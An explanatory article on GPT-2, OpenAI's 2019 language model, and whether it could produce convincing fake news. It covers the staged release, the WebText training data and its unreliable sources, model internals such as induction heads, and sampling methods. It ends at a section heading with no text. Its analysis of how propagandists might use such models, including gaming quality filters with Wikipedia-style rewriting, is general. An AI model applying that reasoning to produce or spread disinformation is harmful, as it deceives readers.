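# GPT-2 and the risk that large language models produce convincing fake news

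## What GPT-2 was and why its makers feared fake news

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that GPT-2 could continue a few lines written by a person for a page or more, in the same style. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of web pages, but it could also answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate at a rudimentary level, with no training in those tasks. OpenAI published a much smaller version that day and withheld the full model, partly for fear that people would misuse it.

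OpenAI was fairly candid about the model's limits in its announcement. GPT-2 sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand, and a good one usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones.

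OpenAI then listed four malicious uses it could imagine: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed the episode for OpenAI nine months later, also listed fake news first. The order may mean little, but OpenAI followed its original list with an argument about propaganda. Programs could already fake images, audio and video, and OpenAI argued that adding text would lower the cost of running a disinformation campaign (an organised effort to spread falsehoods). It added that political actors were already using fake accounts and paid teams to harass people online.

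OpenAI inferred this risk from impressive samples. Its announcement reported no test of whether readers believed GPT-2's news. The closest it came to demonstrating misuse was to train the model further on Amazon reviews, after which it could write reviews for a given star rating and product category. Solaiman and colleagues later acknowledged that OpenAI had been unsure how to characterise the risk. They sorted the possible culprits by skill, from curious or ideological amateurs, through programmers who could build a tool for producing false articles, to well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They thought the well-funded groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive, and also the hardest to observe.

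### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words are single tokens, but the model builds rare names from shorter pieces, down to single bytes (the units in which computers store text) if necessary, so it can assign a probability to any string of characters.

In the technical paper that came with the announcement, Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, start from a standard formula. If a text x consists of the tokens s₁, s₂, … sₙ, then

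p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". In words, the probability of a whole text is the product, over all its tokens, of the probability of each token given the earlier ones. The formula involves no approximation. Any assignment of probabilities to texts factors in this way, so the whole difficulty lies in getting the factors right. After "The prime minister resigned on", a good model gives a lot of probability to "Monday" and very little to "banana". Generating text uses the same factors: the program picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

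The model calculates these probabilities using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The training program runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nothing in this process marks a sentence as true, and predicting a falsehood that many web pages repeat counts as a good prediction. In documentation reproduced by Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, OpenAI warns that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction".

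Users can influence a finished model through the prompt, the text they supply for it to continue. Given a headline and a dateline, the model will probably continue with a news story. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, as with the Amazon reviews. Unlike a prompt, it changes the model's parameters.

### Perplexity

The usual score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next, then exponentiating the result. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the score for the last word depends on the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like".

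Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their average is 2.5, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7. The model did about as well as a program that guesses evenly among five or six tokens at every step. A perfect predictor would score 1, and one that gave equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary would score 50,257. Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. If the model had given the last token 1/1,024 instead of 1/16, the average would rise to 4 and the perplexity to 16.

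Perplexity also depends on the unit of counting. If those four tokens spell only three words, the same predictions give a perplexity per word of 2 to the power 10/3, about 10.1. Radford and colleagues therefore used each test's conventional unit, usually a character, a byte or a word, when comparing GPT-2 with other models. The choice of unit still complicates comparisons. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but pointed out that scores shift with the dataset and with the way a model cuts text into tokens.

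Perplexity is at best indirect evidence of a model's ability to produce convincing fake news, because it measures how well the model predicts what people have written, not whether anyone would believe what the model writes.

### The four sizes

OpenAI trained four models of the same design. Radford and colleagues reserved the name GPT-2 for the largest, though people soon used it for all four. The counts of parameters differ between the original paper and OpenAI's later documents:

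| Model | Parameters in the original paper | Parameters in later documents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 124 million |
| Medium | 345 million | 355 million |
| Large | 762 million | 774 million |
| Full | 1,542 million | 1.5 billion |

The old and new parameter counts describe the same models. In a note in its public code repository, *gpt-2*, OpenAI attributes the old counts to an error but gives no details. Someone probably counted with the vocabulary of GPT-2's predecessor, GPT, which had 40,478 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 9,779 more. Each token needs its own row of parameters, 768 of them in the small model, so the extra tokens add 7.5 million parameters, which is the gap between 117 and 124 million. The same calculation accounts for the gap at the next two sizes.

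The largest GPT-2 model wrote noticeably different prose from the smallest. Radford and colleagues printed both models' continuations of the same passages, without selecting the best attempts. After a passage on the monuments of Muslim Spain, the smallest model wrote of a Spanish Empire in the 9th century BC and a King Alfred II of Sweden. The largest stayed on the subject of the Christian reconquest, in the even tone of an encyclopedia, and wrote that a "Ferdinand IX" won the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189. There was no such victory and no such king, but a reader has to know some history to notice. OpenAI warned in its notes to the code that the models' errors are often subtle enough to be missed in a quick read. The larger model is therefore more troubling for anyone worried about false news, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

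Models have since become far more capable than GPT-2. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a model by the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, as timed on human experts. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts GPT-2 at two seconds on this scale, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the newest models at about a working week. According to figures that Willison (2026) quotes, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and about $73 now buys a model that scores higher on a set of 22 tests.

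### What counts as fake news

Fake news means false stories that someone presents as news in order to deceive. A newspaper that misreports a death toll in good faith is not publishing fake news, because it did not mean to deceive anyone. Nor is a satirist who invents news stories and expects the audience to see the joke. A story is also not false just because software wrote it. In a study of extremist propaganda appended to the report by Solaiman and colleagues, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies note that software was already producing article text in 2019 within a framework that a journalist had set up. If the facts that go in are right, the result can be ordinary news.

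GPT-2's own output shows why the definition of fake news has to include intent. The best-known example in the technical paper is a false news article about the discovery of talking unicorns, but Radford and colleagues printed it as a curiosity and deceived nobody. The invented King Ferdinand is also false, and no one chose that falsehood. Such text becomes fake news when a person knowingly passes it off as a true report, so nobody can identify fake news from the wording alone. A program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text (a detector) may be right about the authorship without showing whether the story is false or whether anyone meant harm.

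OpenAI's phrase, "misleading news articles", is somewhat wider, since an article can mislead by arranging true statements. Much propaganda also falls outside the definition. Newhouse and colleagues suspected that extremists would care less about false news than about flooding comment threads with their views, where a comment's content hardly matters as long as it roughly answers the original post. A language model could help with that even if it never produced a believable article.

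### What the feared misuse requires

To produce convincing fake news on the scale OpenAI feared, a language model must write coherent text that also conveys the falsehood the propagandist wants. A coherent news story stays on one subject for several paragraphs without contradicting itself. But a model can write fluently about an election and still drift from the intended lie about a candidate, and random errors are of little use to a propagandist.

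Readers then have to believe the story, and detectors have to miss it or not be in use. Either condition can hold without the other, since a program may find statistical traces in a text that fools people, or miss a text too clumsy to convince anyone.

GPT-2 changes the threat of fake news only if it is cheaper, faster or better than human writers. People could already produce false news without it, and Newhouse and colleagues point out that fake articles often come from content farms that employ writers. OpenAI estimates that half of the model's attempts on a familiar subject are usable, so a propagandist needs two drafts on average for each article, and somebody has to read both. On an obscure subject, where perhaps one draft in twenty is usable, somebody has to read twenty. Careful selection makes the published articles more believable, but it also brings back the labour that the model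 was supposed to save. An operator who skips the selection saves the wages but also publishes the model's errors, such as descriptions of fires burning under water.

Finally, the story has to reach people, which takes websites, accounts and an audience willing to share it. A language model doesn't supply these by writing the article. If they are what propagandists lack, cheaper text will change little. OpenAI was right to worry about it if propagandists already had the channels and were short of material to publish.

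## The web pages GPT-2 was trained on

Before GPT-2, researchers usually trained a language model on a single kind of text, such as news articles, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues suspected that training on one task and one kind of text was partly why AI systems did well on what they had seen but failed when the task or text changed slightly. They wanted a model that could handle many kinds of text, so they looked for the largest and most varied collection they could get.

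They had some evidence for this. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) had tested language models on pronoun puzzles, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and picks the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. Trinh and Le trained a separate group of ten models on each of five text collections, and compared these groups with one whose models had learned from several different collections. The mixed group scored highest, and the group trained on news scored lowest. The comparison is a little unfair because the sentences in the news collection were in shuffled order. Solving pronoun puzzles is also a very different task from writing an article.

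The obvious source of varied text was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages gathered automatically by a non-profit, but much of it is junk. Trinh and Le ranked its documents by similarity to their puzzles and found many near the bottom that were "mostly unintelligible". Radford and colleagues ran into similar problems in their first experiments. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a later training collection, lists the most common 13-token sequences in Common Crawl. The most common was a row of dashes, which occurred 11 million times. Broken formatting codes and a forum-software prompt to select a forum were also near the top.

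Trinh and Le had avoided the junk by keeping only the 0.1% of documents that most resembled their puzzles. A single model trained on those documents solved 62.6% of the harder puzzles, more than the 61.5% that ten models trained on the other collections solved together. Radford and colleagues didn't want to copy this method, because it means deciding in advance what the model is for. Instead, they used Reddit to remove junk without choosing a subject.

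### How OpenAI built WebText

Reddit is a website where people post links and vote other people's links up or down. A link's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. Radford and colleagues collected the Reddit links that led to outside pages and had at least 3 karma. Paying people to check a whole web archive would have cost far too much, but Reddit's users had already voted on these links for free. The threshold was low, since Reddit counts the submitter's own vote and two more upvotes were enough.

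This produced 45 million links. Two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, extracted the text from the pages. Radford and colleagues left out links created after December 2017 and removed duplicates, non-English pages and everything from Wikipedia. They also did some cleaning that they don't describe in detail. The resulting dataset, WebText, had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. That is fewer than one document for every five links, but they don't report how many pages each step removed.

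OpenAI excluded Wikipedia because many tests of language models use its text, and a model already trained on that text would have had an advantage. This also removed a very large body of text whose editors ask for sources. GPT-2 could still write in the tone of an encyclopedia, as the invented King Ferdinand shows, presumably because it was trained on other reference pages. The cutoff date matters more for fake news. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, the training data contained almost nothing about the previous fourteen months, so anyone who wanted a story about a current event had to describe the event in the prompt.

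OpenAI never published WebText in full. It released only 250,000 documents from the part set aside for testing and a list of the 1,000 most common web domains. Outside researchers therefore mostly study OpenWebText, an open copy that Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made using the same method. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* lists 8,013,769 documents and about 40 GB, which is nearly the same size as WebText. But *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of offensive text in language models and their training data, found an overlap of only about 29% between the two collections, although its method may have missed some matches. Gokaslan and Cohen had gathered links from a somewhat different period. OpenWebText is therefore a good guide to the kinds of page in WebText, but a rougher guide to their proportions.

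### Tasks that turn up by accident

Radford and colleagues argued that varied web pages contain many worked examples that nobody intended as lessons. They printed several from WebText that involve French. In one, a news item about a Canadian election candidate quotes a post in French, then adds "which translates as" and the English, "Lie lie and something will always remain." A model will predict the words after "which translates as" better if it can translate. Nobody has to label the sentence as a translation exercise, because the next token already depends on the French.

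A language detector found only 10 MB of French in WebText, about one part in 4,000, because Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed non-English pages. Researchers who built translation systems without paired examples typically used about 500 times as much French. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, when translating French into English. The best system built without paired examples scored 33.5. When translating English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It did better translating into English because it could draw on its knowledge of English to write the translation.

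Summarising worked in a similar way. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after a news article, short for "too long; didn't read", which people online often write before a summary. GPT-2 then produced something like a summary, though a poor one. Its score fell by 6.4 points without the abbreviation. Writing a news story is a similar task, and WebText contained far more news stories than French text.

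### How much of the collection was news

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, counted the domains in OpenWebText. News organisations fill the top of the list:

| Source | Documents in OpenWebText |
|---|---|
| BBC | 116,000 |
| The Guardian | 115,000 |
| The Washington Post | 89,000 |
| The New York Times | 88,000 |
| Reuters | 79,000 |
| HuffPost | 72,000 |
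| CNN | 70,000 |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of the collection. That conclusion is hard to draw from their count, since the ten largest domains together supply only about a tenth of the documents. 1% of the domains supply 75% of the documents, but that 1% is some 3,000 sites, and the most common include blogging platforms, sports sites and technology magazines as well as newspapers.

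Far fewer pages count as news when they are sorted by genre. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, trained a program to sort them and classed only about 5% of OpenWebText as news reporting. About 42% was argument, such as opinion columns and political blogs, and another 15% was personal writing. The two counts conflict less than they seem to, because a newspaper's website also carries columns and reviews, and a program of this kind will mislabel some pages. Even 5% is about 430,000 news reports, averaging perhaps a thousand words each if they are typical of the collection.

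The pages covered American politics heavily. Three of the ten largest topics that Sharoff found were about current US news, and the word "trump" was more common than "since". GPT-2 wrote best about subjects that appeared often in its training data, so this made it easier to produce political falsehoods in English.

### Learning the form of a news report

News reports follow a fairly fixed form. They have a headline, often a place and a date, a first paragraph that gives the main event, and then quotations from named people or officials. A language model can learn this form by predicting the next word. For example, "said" is likely to follow a closing quotation mark, and an official or organisation is likely to follow "according to". But a fabricated report has the same features, and nothing in the training marks it as false.

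GPT-2 did learn some facts, because many pages repeat them. Radford and colleagues asked it who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, and it answered Charles Darwin with a probability of 83%. It also wrongly named California, rather than Alaska, as the largest American state by land area, with a probability of 59%. Repetition is an even less reliable guide to accuracy in news, because a fresh and accurate report may appear on only a handful of pages, while a popular hoax can appear on more pages than its correction.

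Gururangan and colleagues provide some evidence that the wording of news is a poor guide to its reliability. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used to select web pages for GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The filter is a simple classifier trained to distinguish "good" text from random Common Crawl pages. The good text came from OpenWebText (a recreation of GPT-2's training data), Wikipedia and books. The classifier's scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting did not differ significantly from its scores for 7,700 articles from outlets rated low (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets scored well. The classifier uses only words and short phrases, so a larger model might pick up differences that it missed.

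### What an upvote measures

OpenAI described karma as a rough sign that other users had found a link interesting, whether educational or funny. That description doesn't mention accuracy. Karma does seem to have worked as a way of removing junk. Sharoff classed about 2% of OpenWebText as promotional, compared with 11% of a collection gathered by crawling British websites, and thought that pages several people had upvoted were less likely to be advertising.

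Many Reddit users voted on posts without looking at them. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year from August 2015, through a browser extension the users installed. These users voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had opened neither the content nor the comments first. Almost a third of the voters opened either one before fewer than 20% of their votes. Users were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth, so a link that gets early votes tends to be seen by more voters.

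The participants were volunteers, and a few heavy users may account for many of the votes. Some may also have read the articles elsewhere. But participants evidently often upvoted articles based on the headline alone, which can be appealing even when the story is false.

### Unreliable sources in WebText

*Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) found that Reddit users submitted 633,585 links to news sites listed as unreliable and 7,546,917 to sites listed as reliable, so about 8% went to the unreliable sites. WebText's karma threshold would have excluded some of these links.

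The best evidence about WebText itself is in *RealToxicityPrompts*. WebText's documents come without web addresses, so the researchers matched their text against OpenWebText, where the addresses are known, and looked up the sites in a database of news reliability ratings. About 2.3 million documents were in both collections, and at least 272,000 of them came from news sites with low or mixed ratings. The paper reports this as at least 12% of the matched documents that had a rating. But 272,000 is about 12% of all the matched documents, rated or not, so the proportion among rated documents was probably higher. The ratings apply to whole sites, and unreliable sites also publish true stories, so neither figure is an estimate of how many pages were false.

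The same researchers found at least 63,000 matched documents that users had shared on subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that Reddit has banned or quarantined (restricted access to). At least 40,000 were from r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 were from r/WhiteRights. OpenAI's blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits did not exclude these documents.

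Such pages trained GPT-2 in the style of partisan and conspiratorial writing. Removing them would probably have made that style harder for it to produce, but wouldn't have made it truthful. Grover, a model trained only on news, soon showed that a model can learn to write false reports by training on accurate ones.

### How developers filter web text now

Developers have since returned to Common Crawl and worked on better filters. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) recounts that they first used simple rules and removed duplicates, then turned to classifiers. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, developers had a language model score sample pages for educational value and trained a smaller program to predict those scores. Such predicted scores are now used to select pages, as Reddit votes were for WebText. For example, *IMU-1*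 (2026) describes keeping web pages that scored above 2.75 on a scale from 0 to 5, and raising the threshold to 3.2 for a later stage of training.

Selecting pages with a classifier is probably a better way to find textbooks, but it does little to establish whether pages are true. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines a page's quality as its predicted usefulness for training, and warns that this differs from the document's intrinsic quality. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that these classifiers can reward a page for sounding like Wikipedia, and that rewriting a text in that style can raise its score enough to pass the filter. The paper points out that malicious actors could exploit this to promote their agenda. The three upvotes used to select pages for GPT-2 were also easy to fake.

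Some developers now try to filter for accuracy. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a program that scored 322 million rows of Common Crawl text for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and the developers kept only texts above the median on all three. The median is a relative standard, so a text passes the accuracy test if it scores higher than half of the collection. The program also scores accuracy from the text alone, and a well-written false report of a plausible event may contain no sign that it is false.

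## How GPT-2 produces several coherent paragraphs

GPT-2's best-known text began with two sentences written by a person in the style of a wire report. They announced that a scientist had found a herd of unicorns in a remote Andean valley and that the unicorns spoke perfect English. GPT-2 added nine paragraphs, in which a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz explores the valley, meets the herd and speaks to the press. The article stays on its subject and keeps Pérez's name to the end, although GPT-2 had no outline. It produced the text one token at a time, repeating the same calculation several hundred times.

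### From text to probabilities

GPT-2's software first splits the prompt into tokens, using a method called byte-level byte-pair encoding. OpenAI fixed the list of tokens before training the model. To build such a list, a program starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and adds that pair to the list as a new piece. It repeats this until it has added 50,000 pieces, by which point common words have become single pieces. The 256 bytes, the 50,000 new pieces and a marker for the end of a document make up the 50,257 tokens.

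GPT-2's byte pair encoding is a compromise between reading bytes and reading words. Radford and colleagues had tried models that read single bytes, but these predicted text less well. Starting from Unicode characters would have required a vocabulary of more than 130,000 entries before the first merge. They also stopped the program from merging letters with punctuation, because it was filling the vocabulary with variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". GPT-2 can spell out rare names, which suits it to news, where many names are too new or obscure to be in any list of words made in advance.

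Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The model adds a second vector for the token's position in the text and passes the sum through its layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token and has 12 layers, while the largest uses 1,600 numbers and has 48 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed.

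After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. It converts the scores u₁, u₂, … into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + …)

The program then draws the next token and starts again.

### How a name carries over to a later paragraph

An attention step consists of several "heads" that work in parallel, 12 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each position so far. A close match gives a high score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

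GPT-2 splits the name "Nathan", an example used in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), into "N" and "athan". Suppose a news story opens with this name and its third paragraph has just begun with "N". Given only "N", GPT-2 favours common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". If "Nathan" has already appeared in the text, GPT-2 gives "athan" a much higher probability.

Two attention heads in different layers can produce this effect. In the first paragraph, a head in a lower layer adds to the vector of "athan" the information that the previous token was "N". In the third paragraph, a head in a higher layer, called an induction head, computes a query at the new "N" that matches keys carrying this information. It therefore gives most of its weight to the earlier "athan", and its output raises the score of "athan" as the next token.

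In an invented example, the earlier "athan" gets a matching score of 5 and 100 other tokens each get 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, "athan" receives 148/248 of the weight, or 60%, and each other token receives 0.4%. The head's output then adds 3 to the final score of "athan", which multiplies its odds by exp(3), or about 20. If "athan" had a probability of 5% without the head, it now has 51%.

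The mechanism for repeating a name needs two layers because the old "athan" and the new "N" at first share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. *Talking Heads* (2024) traces the mechanism in the smallest GPT-2 to a particular pair of heads in neighbouring layers. It also works for names that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the rule "what followed this token last time will follow it again" holds whatever the tokens are. GPT-2 can therefore invent an official and keep naming him correctly, which is useful for a false news story.

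An attention head can give a token 600 places back as much weight as the one just before, so distance limits it much less than it limited earlier designs. Before GPT-2, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that a standard LSTM effectively used only about 200 tokens of context, roughly a long paragraph.

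### What researchers have found inside GPT-2 small

An induction head completes a name once its first token appears, but the model also has to choose which name to write. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied that choice in the smallest GPT-2, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name had an average probability of 49%, since "the" or "his" could also follow.

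To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output for the same sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the right name's lead shrank. They traced most of the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads, helped by induction heads, detect that "John" has already occurred. Others then reduce the weight that "John" receives in later layers. Finally, name mover heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name, here "Mary", and copy it to the output. They copy other names too. When Wang and colleagues fed these heads various names, the name was among the head's five top outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

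Two attention heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the penalty in training for a confident mistake. Other heads copy the right name only after the researchers disable the usual name movers. The explanation, which covers 26 heads, also failed the strictest of the researchers' own tests of completeness.

Later work mostly supports this explanation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analyzed the model with a different method and found close agreement, with small differences depending on which name came first. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested changed prompts, including some that repeat both names, so that dropping the repeated name no longer gives an answer. The model did worse on these prompts but still had some success, so the simple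 rule can't fully explain its behavior. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the small model's accuracy on the original task at 79.7%, well below 99.3%, probably because it is harder for "Mary" to score higher than every other token than to score higher than "John".

All this explains how GPT-2 gets one word right in one kind of sentence. Olsson and colleagues argue more broadly that induction heads also match loosely similar patterns, and that this accounts for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than early ones. They showed this in small models without feed-forward steps by disabling the heads, but acknowledge that they had only correlations for large models. Copying circuits probably keep the cast of characters stable across an article, but these studies don't explain how GPT-2 constructs a plot.

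### What changed from the first GPT

OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, its 2018 predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI also doubled the context, the stretch of text that the model can use at once, from 512 to 1,024 tokens, and changed two technical details that affect training. Because OpenAI made these changes together, its own results can't show which one made the text more coherent, but other experiments help identify it.

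The evidence is best for size. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, gave models the beginnings of about 50 children's stories, had each model write ten continuations of each, and asked GPT-4, a much later OpenAI model, to grade them out of 10:

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

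The three GPT-2 models had the same training data, so the differences in their writing are probably due to size. Consistency improved with each increase in size, but grammar barely improved from the medium model to the large one.

But Eldan and Li also showed that a small model can write coherently. They trained tiny models on simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. One with 28 million parameters continued a story about bad soup sensibly. In the continuation by the full GPT-2, which is more than 50 times larger, a girl complained about the soup and then shouted, "I like my soup old and fresh!" The largest small model, with roughly 80 million parameters, scored above 9 for consistency. The comparison favours the small models, because the prompts resembled their training stories and GPT-4 was grading imitations of its own writing.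 Still, it suggests that GPT-2 needed its size mainly because it had to cover everything on the web. A propagandist with one narrow subject might need only a much smaller model.

Keeping track of context seems to depend especially on the number of layers. Eldan and Li's single-layer model failed every prompt that required it, though it got some facts right. Getting facts right depended more on the length of the vectors. GPT-2 had both more layers and longer vectors than GPT.

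The effect of more data is harder to isolate. In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019), See, Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on stories from Reddit and compared it with the Fusion Model, a storytelling system with about twice as many parameters. They tested whether each model gave a story a higher probability after its true prompt than after nine others. GPT-2 did so 80% of the time and the Fusion Model 40%. GPT-2 was also better at recognising when two neighbouring sentences had been swapped, with an error rate of 2.2% against 3.4%. It had learned from 45 times as much text, but it also had a different attention design, which See and colleagues suspect explains its closer fit to the prompt.

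O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained models of GPT-2's design on Wikipedia articles and found that increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity by only about 4%. They then trained new models with the distant part of the context altered. Shuffling its sentences removed only 14% to 17% of the benefit of the longer context, while scrambling all its words removed 84% of the benefit for the tokens furthest from it. Earlier text from the same article was a poor substitute, so the benefit doesn't come only from knowing the topic. The models seem to have used distant text largely as a store of names and phrases, and to have made little use of the order of events. These experiments measured prediction, which O'Connor and Andreas warn is different from generating coherent text.

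The unicorn article doesn't show that GPT-2's longer context made its writing more coherent. The article and its prompt total about 375 words, which would probably just have fitted into GPT's 512-token context. The longer context would make a difference in a longer article, because a model can't copy a name that has dropped out of its context.

The two technical changes are only plausible causes, because Radford and colleagues report no experiment that leaves either of them out. The first change was to layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard average and spread. OpenAI moved it to the start of each attention and feed-forward step and added another normalisation after the last layer. The second change was to multiply some of the random starting weights by 1/√N, where N is the number of steps that add to the vector. A sum of N random contributions is about √N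 times as large as one of them, so with 100 steps, multiplying each by 1/10 keeps the total at its normal size. Both changes probably made it easier to train 48 layers.

### Drawing the next token

The same model can write a readable article or nonsense, depending on how the program uses the model's probabilities to choose words. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave the unicorn prompt to the second-largest GPT-2. They first used beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. The model named a Mexican university and kept repeating the name. When they instead drew words from the full list of probabilities, the model wrote nonsense in which the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and said, "Lunch, marge."

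Always taking likely words leads to loops. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable, so the model has difficulty stopping. Drawing from the full list of 50,257 tokens sometimes produces words that don't fit. Most tokens are wrong at any given point, and the model gives each of them a tiny probability, but these probabilities add up. If 40,000 bad tokens each have a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, the program draws one of them about every 25 tokens.

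Developers therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing. There are three common ways:

- **Top-k sampling** keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the top three have 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.20. With k = 3, the program divides each by 0.80, which gives 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19.
- **Nucleus sampling**, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total p. With p = 0.6, the first two tokens suffice, since 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Rescaled, they have 0.62 and 0.38.
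- **Temperature** divides all the scores by a number t before the softmax. A t below 1 favours the likely tokens. At t = 0.5, the three tokens that top-k sampling kept would go from 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19 to about 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling because no single k suits every position. After "the University of La", only a few tokens make sense, and k = 40 lets in dozens of bad ones. After "The scientists saw a", hundreds make sense, and k = 40 throws most of them away. They tested the methods on 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens each:

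| Method | Perplexity of the text | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Most probable token every time | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Full list | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Human text is much less predictable than the text that the model rates most probable. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious. For the unicorn article, OpenAI had GPT-2 choose each token from the 40 it rated most probable (k = 40). Text generated this way rarely gets stuck in loops, but it is too predictable, which leaves statistical traces that a detector can pick up.

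A theoretical argument also supports cutting off unlikely tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that dropping every token below a certain probability can guarantee that each remaining token could come next in real text, though such a token can still make a sentence false or silly.

### Why small errors matter over length

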